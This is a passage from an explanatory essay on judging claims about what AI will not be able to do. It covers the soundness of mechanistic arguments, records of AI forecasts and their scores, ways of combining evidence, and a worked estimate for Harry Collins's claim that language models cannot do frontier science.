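Suppose a reader thinks a mechanistic argument has a 40% chance of being sound, and would give the claim a 95% probability if the argument is sound and 15% if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6, or 47%. Adopting the 95% because the argument is persuasive ignores the chance that it is wrong. If the reader finds a flaw in the argument, the probability should fall to 15%, not to zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

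Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by separately considering its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

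In a theorem about neural networks, the model is usually less reliable than the mathematics or the proof. The mathematics may be 98% likely to be adequate and the proof 97% likely to be correct, but if the idealised network has only a 42% chance of resembling the real system in the ways that matter, the whole argument has a 40% chance of being sound. The popular version of Hahn's theorem failed because it left out written steps, roughly as Kelvin's estimate failed because it left out radioactivity, though Hahn had stated the relevant assumption.

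Mistakes in calculation are more common than one might expect. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding or copying. The literature on hallucination has some too, in papers by capable researchers. To prove that every model fails infinitely often, Mohsin and colleagues match question k with the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. They state that each model comes up infinitely many times, but that remainder is always k, so each comes up only once. The theorem still holds, because Xu and colleagues prove it another way. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as two points, but their formula gives three. Neither mistake affects the main conclusions.

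Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments that reach the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 40% chance of being sound, there is a 64% chance that at least one is, and the 47% rises to 66%. Two theorems that both assume a model without written steps or tools are not independent, because the same change to the system defeats both.

### Should a good mechanism override the record?

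If a theorem really covers the claim, the sceptics' past mistakes are irrelevant. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. When n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, and no computer will ever write them all out. As Kalai and colleagues point out, even an AI with superhuman abilities can't violate the laws of computational complexity. Past claims rested on arguments of every quality, so judging a proof by their track record ignores what we know about the proof.

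An argument from how the system works can also provide information that a record of failed predictions can't. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at reasoning problems that the theory had identified as hard for transformers. People could tell from the theory where models that answer immediately would fail, and that letting them write out their steps would help. Someone who had only counted failed predictions would have expected progress without knowing where it would come from.

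The case against letting an argument from how the system works override the track record of similar arguments is that people are poor judges of whether such an argument applies to the real system. They often trust a claim because it comes with a proof, even if the proof doesn't establish it, and the assumption that fails is often one that nobody thought to state. Engineers also look for ways around known obstacles, so publishing a limit may help them overcome it. Arguments such as LeCun's and Saba's seemed conclusive to able researchers. A reader who feels equally sure of a new argument should estimate its chance of being sound from how often arguments of that type have held up.

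Under the formula, the record hardly matters when the argument is almost certain to be sound. At 99% soundness, raising the claim's probability in the unsound case from 15% to 60% moves the result only from 94% to 95%. At 40% soundness, the same change moves it from 47% to 74%. An argument from how the system works should therefore override the record when its assumptions match the claim almost word for word. That happens mostly with narrow claims, such as those about a fixed network that must answer at once on inputs of any length. For the broad claims that people argue about, the argument is rarely likely enough to be sound. If the probability in the unsound case is 15%, a reader would need to think the argument 81% likely to be sound to reach 80% belief in the claim.

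The chemist who doubts that AI agents will find a better catalyst by the end of 2031 cites a theorem about what a transformer can't calculate in a single pass. The agent will make many thousands of passes, keep notes and use laboratory instruments, so the theorem has perhaps a 5% chance of supporting the claim. If the reader would otherwise give the claim a 70% probability, because laboratory work is slow and expensive, the theorem raises this to 71%. Nearly all the support comes from the difficulty of laboratory work, but human chemists face the same difficulty and still find better catalysts, which weakens this reason too.

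## How well have people judged what AI would not do?

Weighing a failed test or a theorem about transformers requires judging several probabilities. Researchers have compared many such judgements with what happened. In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected AI to solve well-defined problems later than it did. But since the 1950s experts have expected human-level AI far too early, and public figures still often predict AI advances too early.

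### A tournament from 2022

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They also included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments such as the one that the Good Judgment Project won. Of the 172 questions, 38 had an answer by mid-2025. The institute's summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had put on the AI results that occurred:

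| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

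score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad gold, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. Both did far worse than a coin toss. (The Good Judgment Project used an older version that also counts the error on "no", which doubles the score. That is why random guessing scored about 0.5 there.)

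Under this scoring rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 20% likely expects a score of 0.16 from saying 20%, 0.20 from saying 0%, and 0.25 from saying 50%.

One bad forecast doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen. The benchmark figures appear to be the chances that people gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, so the result itself set the threshold. For a perfectly calibrated group, such figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average of 50%. The two groups' figures, 9.7% and 24.6%, should therefore be judged against 50% rather than 100%, but both are still too low.

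These people were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

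### Forecasts of famous proofs

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. In August and September 2025, it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a $1 million prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one.

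In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast from 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Many of the low forecasts relied on claims about what AI could not do. Some panelists wrote that language models could not do such work without entirely new architectures, or that pattern matching would never amount to deep creativity. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. People who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving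 one.

On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution by an internal AI system, with a proof in Lean. The problem is whether the equations for smooth fluid flow can break down, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they sometimes can. DeepMind's head was nearly right about the date, although a rival solved it first. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was settled in November. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried its model on all six problems then open, and that its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

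Yet the LEAP question is still open, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven years to recognize the one earlier solution. A forecast of 20% will score 0.64 if the institute recognizes an AI solution by 2030, and 0.04 if it takes longer.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only 2% because this rule made it almost impossible. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The experts' 10% for 2027 suggests that many had overlooked the rule or were answering a different question. Their 20% for 2030 therefore reflects judgements about both AI and how fast a committee works, so the gap between 20% and what happened is not entirely an error about AI.

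Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were clearer and less accurate. The median Metaculus forecast was still 2035 when the proof appeared, and Häggström notes that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. The forecast on an earlier Metaculus question, which had only 21 forecasters, was December 2059. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, a median nine years away implies about a 7% chance in the next year and 0.8% in the next 40 days. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later judged that its biggest mistake was not asking why someone would pose the question just then.

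The night before the announcement, a dinner guest asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He said one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved a weaker result in the same direction. That earlier result was better evidence of how close a proof was than the length of time the problem had been open.

People can also overreact to a surprise. Within about a week of the proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

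### One year ahead

Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
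| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some participants also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result. The average was about 80%, which is good calibration. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did.

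The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was some 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, and the two errors partly cancelled in the overall median.

The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is about the same as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

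The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026. In each of five fields she chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
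| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Making games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
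| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, games a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. The number of successes alone gives less support for this. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. By mid-August there were two clear successes, or four on a generous reading. The evidence for faster progress comes mostly from mathematics, and even there the journal prediction is arguable, since several people told her that AI could find the results but not explain them well enough to write the paper. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for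 AI.

Experts underestimated AI progress on another measure in 2026. In April and May, LEAP asked how long the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured in human working time. The median answers were between three and four hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

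### Seventy years of missed deadlines

The opposite error, expecting too much of AI, has a longer history. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources and found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

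Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the hype of those years. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other serious errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. Both groups were wrong, but the 42% who said it would take more than 50 years have not been proved wrong.

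Sceptics of the time also made good judgements. Muehlhauser thinks Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the AI methods of his day were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. His criticisms held up well as claims about those methods but not as claims about digital computers in general, much as with Marcus's essay on deep learning hitting a wall.

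Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third of the experts put it 16 to 25 years away, as did a similar share of non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference. They had expected this because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI don't get. The sample has weaknesses. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from three small groups, and early predictions with distant dates can't have failed yet.

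Recent forecasts with deadlines have been no more accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 forecasts about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was partly right, and one was correct. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Victor Taelin, who had been sure that GPTs would never solve his token puzzle, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Marcus made the correct forecast, which was that in 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage.

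That list has a selection effect, which its compiler acknowledges, because people who make striking short-term predictions usually expect a lot from AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, has the same problem because it covers the "loudest" predictions. Of the five graded by September 2026, one had come true. Surveys that ask everyone the same question are better evidence of how people judge AI in general, but lists like these are a better guide to what to expect from a confident announcement.

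A predicted ability can also arrive soon after its deadline. One of the 12 forecasts gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That didn't happen, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36. But an OpenAI system solved one about eight months after the deadline. Most of the LEAP panel had thought this unlikely even by 2030.

### How large a correction do the records support?

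Whether forecasts of AI progress turn out too slow or too early seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the time horizon. Forecasters have underestimated progress mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, such as mathematics, hacking contests and exam questions. Predictions that AI would take over whole jobs or match people at everything have mostly been too early. Revenue is an exception, a practical outcome that forecasters badly underestimated.

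How far ahead people forecast may also matter. The one-year benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, while the three-year forecasts from 2022 were far too low. But the 2025 group already expected fast progress and knew about ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the horizon rather than from who answered and when. In LEAP, the same people forecast for several dates, but most of those dates haven't arrived yet.

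For checkable tasks, it seems reasonable to correct forecasts modestly, but not to triple the odds every time. Tripling the superforecasters' average odds on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament would have matched the experts' odds, which were still too low. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that forecasters' odds on such tasks are about right, and gives 25% each to their being three times too low and three times too high. Then an event that forecasters put at 10% happens. Its probability was 10% if their odds were right, 25% if they were too low and 3.6% if they were too high. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now be 51% sure that the odds are too low, and should put the next such event at about 17%, up from 12% before the surprise. After four independent surprises of this kind, that probability would be 24%. If forecasters think a claimed limit is 90% likely to hold, the reader should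 therefore put it at 83% after one surprise and 76% after four.

The four surprises of 2025 were far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If one cause fully determined all four, that chance could be as high as 1 in 43. In general, n results with a correlation of r between each pair count as roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, four results count as only 1.3, so the correction should be much closer to 17% than to 24%.

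The mathematical surprises of 2026 overlap in the same way. Those involving an Olympiad problem, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis may all have the same main cause, which is that AI is easier to train when a program can check its answers. Someone who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will expect too much of AI in fields where programs can't easily check answers.

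The right correction also depends on the forecasters, who can change. LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, and the market on P versus NP may have overestimated AI. A reader who adjusts a new forecast by the full error of 2022 may be correcting a mistake that forecasters no longer make. These records support little or no correction in AI's favour for the chemist's claim about catalysts, which depends on months of laboratory work.

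### Keeping and scoring a record

The people in these surveys found out how good their judgement was because they had written down probabilities, and anyone can do the same. Each written forecast needs a date, the exact claim, a probability, a deadline, the result that would settle it and a sentence of reasons. It also helps to read the detailed rules of whatever body will decide the question, as Mayland did. A reader who changes their mind should add a new forecast and leave the old one unchanged.

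Here is an invented record of five limit claims, each with a one-year deadline:

| AI will not, within a year ... | Probability that the claim holds | Did it hold? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a certain open problem in geometry | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Get full marks in a physics contest | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Translate a novel to a publisher's satisfaction | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Run a small shop at a profit | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
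| Rewire a house | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |

The average score of 0.14 means little without a comparison to a simple rule on the same questions. Giving every claim 75%, this person's average probability, would have scored 0.26, so their judgement about individual claims improved the score. But only 60% of the claims held, and both failures were in subjects with checkable answers. If that pattern lasted through many more entries, they should lower their probabilities only for claims in such subjects.

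Checking calibration takes many more entries. If a person's "80%" claims hold only 65% of the time, there is still about a 12% chance that at least 16 out of 20 will hold, which would make the person look well calibrated. Short deadlines help because they bring more results sooner. For a claim about 2031, the reader can add forecasts for each earlier year, or for easier steps on the way, as Cotra did with her paired tasks.

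The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities given to something that then happened. Somebody who gave the Olympiad gold a 0.1% chance would have scored 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.955, although the superforecasters' probability was more than 20 times as high. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, separates the two much better, at 6.9 against 3.8. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to something that then happened, so if a person says "never" and means 0%, later correct forecasts can't make up for a single counterexample.

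## How are the parts combined into one estimate?

A reader now has judgements about how often similar limit claims have failed, what today's models can and can't do, and how good the argument for this limit is. People usually combine such judgements into one probability by adjusting a base rate, multiplying odds or averaging several forecasting models, but any of these methods can lead them to count the same evidence twice.

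### Adjusting, multiplying and averaging

The quickest method is to adjust a base rate. If 60% of similar claims have held and models are failing this task unusually badly, a reader might move to 70%. The estimate stays close to the record, but the method doesn't set the size of the adjustment, so two people with the same facts can end up at 65% and 90%.

Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios requires a number for every piece of evidence, and small errors in those numbers multiply. A reader who gives five worthless pieces of evidence a ratio of 1.5 each will go from 50% to 88% confidence.

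To average models, the reader gets a probability from each way of thinking and takes a weighted average. Suppose the record of past claims gives 60%, a trend in test scores gives 20%, and an argument about mechanism gives 90%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 54%. This is exactly right if only one model is correct and each weight is the probability that its model is the correct one. The formula for arguments that may be flawed is an average of this kind.

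Some people use the geometric mean of the odds instead, multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The plain average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The geometric mean has done better in at least two large sets of real forecasts, where each person had already weighed everything they knew. But it falls to zero if any forecaster says 0%, so it is a poor choice for combining models when one of them implies that deep learning will never achieve the ability.

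Averaging can also give evidence too little weight. If two people start at 50% and each moves to 80% on independent evidence, their average is 80%, but combining their evidence with Bayes' rule gives 94%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence has to take into account the evidence already counted. For example, Victor Taelin saw models fail his token puzzle and proposed a reason in their architecture. A critic who has seen a failure can nearly always think of a plausible explanation for it, whether or not the limit is real, so the argument adds little once the failure is counted. Suppose a reader starts with a 40% probability that the limit is real and gives the failure a ratio of 2. The argument might then deserve a ratio of only 1.1, which gives 59%. Giving the argument a ratio of 2 as well would give 73%.

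With base rates, double-counting usually happens when the reason for choosing a class is used again to adjust that class's rate. For example, the chemist's claim about catalysts belongs with claims about physical work, because laboratory work is slow. If 70% of those claims hold, a reader who then doubles the odds because laboratory work is slow will get 82%, although the 70% already accounts for the slowness.

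The same overlap distorts an average. In the example with three models, if the reader chose the past claims because of the mechanism, those two models depend on one idea but together get 70% of the weight. If they instead share half the weight, in the same proportions as before, and the trend gets the other half, the result falls from 54% to 44%. The reader can guard against this by listing the facts and noting the one place where each enters the calculation.

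### Harry Collins's argument

Harry Collins is a sociologist of science who spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. In September 2026, days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, he argued that such successes don't extend to frontier science. His paper *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* begins with BACON, a 1980s program that people credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to work out which observations to treat as data.

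Collins grants that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where somebody has already fixed the rules or cleaned the data. His examples include games, mathematics and "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, whose specialists agree on the basic entities and lack only the resources to explore them all. In other sciences, much of the work is deciding what to look for and what counts as a result.

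Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that language models can't do that work because new science starts in conversation within small groups of experts, before anyone writes it down. For example, many early builders of one type of carbon dioxide laser followed the circuit diagram, but their lasers didn't work because they had put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made one of the leads too long. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the lead short. The builders only later described the difference in terms of inductance. Someone who knew only the diagrams would not have known to keep the lead short, and a language model is in the same position at the start of every new field.

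New words get their meaning in the same conversations. The magazine's introduction to Collins's essay says that scientists must be able to invent language for unforeseen problems, and that without involvement with practising scientists, AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery". This claim rests on a view Collins set out in 2024, that human intelligence belongs to societies and not to individuals. On this view, a model seems to get cleverer mainly because people have written down more.

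Collins's argument is better than most mechanistic arguments. It is compatible with what AI has already done, and it doesn't rule out discoveries by people, who can join a research group. He had also written about hypernormal science by 2023, so he didn't invent that exception to explain away the Navier–Stokes proof.

His experimental evidence is weaker. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, which hold a car and two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch, which doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne set the same game after an apocalypse. All 20 language models they tested advised switching, while the ten people whose answers they used all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. But Collins and Thorne had discarded four other human answers, two of them for giving no reasons. They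 had also just explained the original puzzle to the human participants, who may have looked for what was different as a result.

Collins and Thorne expect models to pass within a year or two, and say this will only show that people have written about the puzzle. No single success would refute that explanation, but if it is right, each new generation of models should fail unpublished puzzles about as badly as the last. One observation already counts against it. After ChatGPT learned to handle a version with glass doors, Collins tried one in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and he and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

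Collins and Thorne also describe how the limit might be overcome. Models are becoming able to handle speech, so one could learn from conversation in a community of physicists, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a physicist's general apprenticeship, and they worry that nobody could control what models picked up from speech. These obstacles don't make it impossible. Collins and Thorne call themselves "analysts not prophets", and Collins answers "Not yet" when he asks whether anyone can build a machine that mimics people perfectly.

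### Three versions and a refuting result

Collins gives no date, so here are three versions with different horizons:

- By the end of 2028, no language model working alone will make a frontier discovery. "Alone" means with written reasoning and published text, but no other tools and no access to experts' conversations.
- By the end of 2036, no system built on a language model will make one, whatever tools, robots or recordings of meetings it uses.
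- No system built on a language model will ever make one.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicts long disputes over what counts as a discovery by a language model. A refuting result therefore needs terms that Collins could accept in advance:

- The field. Collins and a critic agree on a list of fields in which specialists still disagree about what to measure. Mathematics and molecular biology are not on it.
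- The discovery. The AI proposes a new concept that changes what specialists treat as data or as a result.
- The uptake. Before the deadline, at least five research groups with no ties to the developer use the concept in published work.
- The origin. A search of papers, talks and the developer's records finds nobody who had the idea earlier.
- The permitted help. People may run experiments and answer questions, but may not suggest the concept. The AI may submit at most ten proposals, so that people don't find the good one among thousands.
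- The judges. Each side picks one specialist, and those two pick a third.

The uptake condition uses Collins's own standard. He prefers to say that Kepler's laws were "established", and he and Thorne hold that nothing becomes science until an expert community has contested it. He could still object that the community established the result, but that is also true of human discoveries.

### Starting figures

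Every input below is illustrative. Nobody has counted these classes, and readers should substitute their own numbers.

For the 2028 deadline, one reference class is claims that language models can't do some kind of work that only experts can judge. Suppose that 2 of 12 such claims were refuted within two years. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a 3/14 chance of being refuted, and so a 79% chance of holding. The other estimate uses how long people have already been trying, which is about four years counting from ChatGPT's release. Five groups would need at least a year to take up a new concept, so the AI must propose it by the end of 2027, which leaves one year. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule then gives the claim a 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, chance of holding. The average of the two estimates is 79%.

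The estimate for 2036 has to draw on older claims, because no claim about modern language models has a ten-year record yet. Suppose that 3 of 10 older claims about AI and expert-judged work were proved wrong within ten years, which gives the next one a 67% chance of holding. With a four-year record and nine years left, the time rule gives 1/(1 + 9/4), or 31%. The rule is less reliable here because nine years is more than twice the record. But the older claims date from decades when AI improved much more slowly, so the time rule gets three quarters of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.75 × 31% + 0.25 × 67%, or 40%.

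Both rules give "never" a probability of zero, so the reader has to assign one directly. Here it is 10%, which covers strict impossibility and the chance that developers abandon language models for something else before one succeeds. The lack of any success so far was certain if success never comes, and perhaps 70% likely if it eventually does. The ratio of those likelihoods, 1/0.7, raises the 10% to 14%.

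### Adjusting for the evidence of 2026

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides the best evidence on Collins's side. It reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist) without prompting, which people do more freely. The models did worst in fields with several competing schools and changing theories, as Collins would expect. But reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than older ones, so part of the weakness may be temporary. The survey gets a ratio of 1.5 for 2028 and 1.1 for the two longer versions, because a weakness in 2026 is poor evidence about models in 2036.

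AI's successes in mathematics and physics are evidence on the other side. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes how he challenged AI companies to do a very long calculation in particle theory, and Claude completed it within a month. He had chosen a problem that needed difficult computation rather than a new idea, so Collins would class it with chess. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

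Anthropic's announcement of a biological discovery adds almost nothing to the estimate. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system with only high-level direction from scientists, and nobody yet knows its function. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that 950 agents had spotted a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Critics think the real discovery would be finding out what the pattern does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had found the pattern first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that Claude learned of the pattern this way. In any case,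 Collins had exempted molecular biology from his claim.

If Collins's argument is right, we would expect all these successes, so they don't count against it. If it is wrong, nothing special separates frontier science from other work and general progress is a good guide, so the successes do count. We next estimate the probability of each version assuming the argument is wrong. Because the successes share a cause, we give them a single combined ratio for each version. It is 0.8 for the 2028 version, because most of the successes relied on tools which that version excludes, and 0.5 for the two longer versions.

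For 2028, multiplying the starting odds of 3.83 by 1.5 and 0.8 gives 4.59, or 82%. For 2036, multiplying 0.66 by 1.1 and 0.5 gives 0.36, or 27%. The 2036 ratios also lower "never" from 14% to 8%. The lack of a refuting result so far gets no separate ratio because the starting figures already include it.

### Adding the argument

The last step is to average over whether Collins's argument is sound. The argument has perhaps a 40% chance of covering a language model that works alone from published text. That chance drops to 10% for systems of every kind, because Collins and Thorne themselves describe a system that learns inside a research group, and to 3% for "never". If the argument does cover a version of the claim, that version gets a probability of 95%, which leaves room for a surprise. The 2028 version gets 82% if the argument doesn't cover it, so its combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.82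 × 0.6, or 87%.

| Illustrative figures for the chance that the claim holds | Language model alone, 2028 | Any system, 2036 | Any system, never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 79% | 40% | 14% |
| After the evidence, if the argument is unsound | 82% | 27% | 8% |
| Chance that the argument is sound | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| Final estimate | 87% | 33% | 11% |
| Range | 73–94% | 22–69% | 3–24% |

The ranges come from varying together the starting figure and the probability that the argument is sound. For 2028, the starting figure runs from 67% to 90% and the probability of soundness from 10% to 60%. For "never", the starting figure, initially 10%, runs from 3% to 20% and the probability of soundness from 1% to 10%. The estimates for the different versions also have to be consistent. Someone who chooses 24% for "never" can't choose 22% for 2036, because a claim that holds forever also holds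 until 2036.

The Monty Hall results aren't counted as separate evidence because they support the argument, so they already affect the estimate through the probability that the argument is sound. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, makes a second argument. It calls language models "structurally incapable" of inventing a new cause for a surprising fact, because they can't do thought experiments grounded in physical experience as Einstein did. If this argument were independent of Collins's and had a 20% chance of being sound, the 2028 figure would rise only from 87% to 89%. The argument is also no stronger than Collins's against systems of every kind. DeepMind's Zahavy suggests, according to The Decoder, that simulated worlds in which an agent can intervene might supply what is missing.

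### Which inputs matter most?

For 2036, the most influential inputs are the starting figure and the chance that the argument is sound. The table shows the probability that no system built on a language model makes a frontier discovery by then, with the other illustrative inputs unchanged:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Start at 31% | Start at 40% | Start at 67% |
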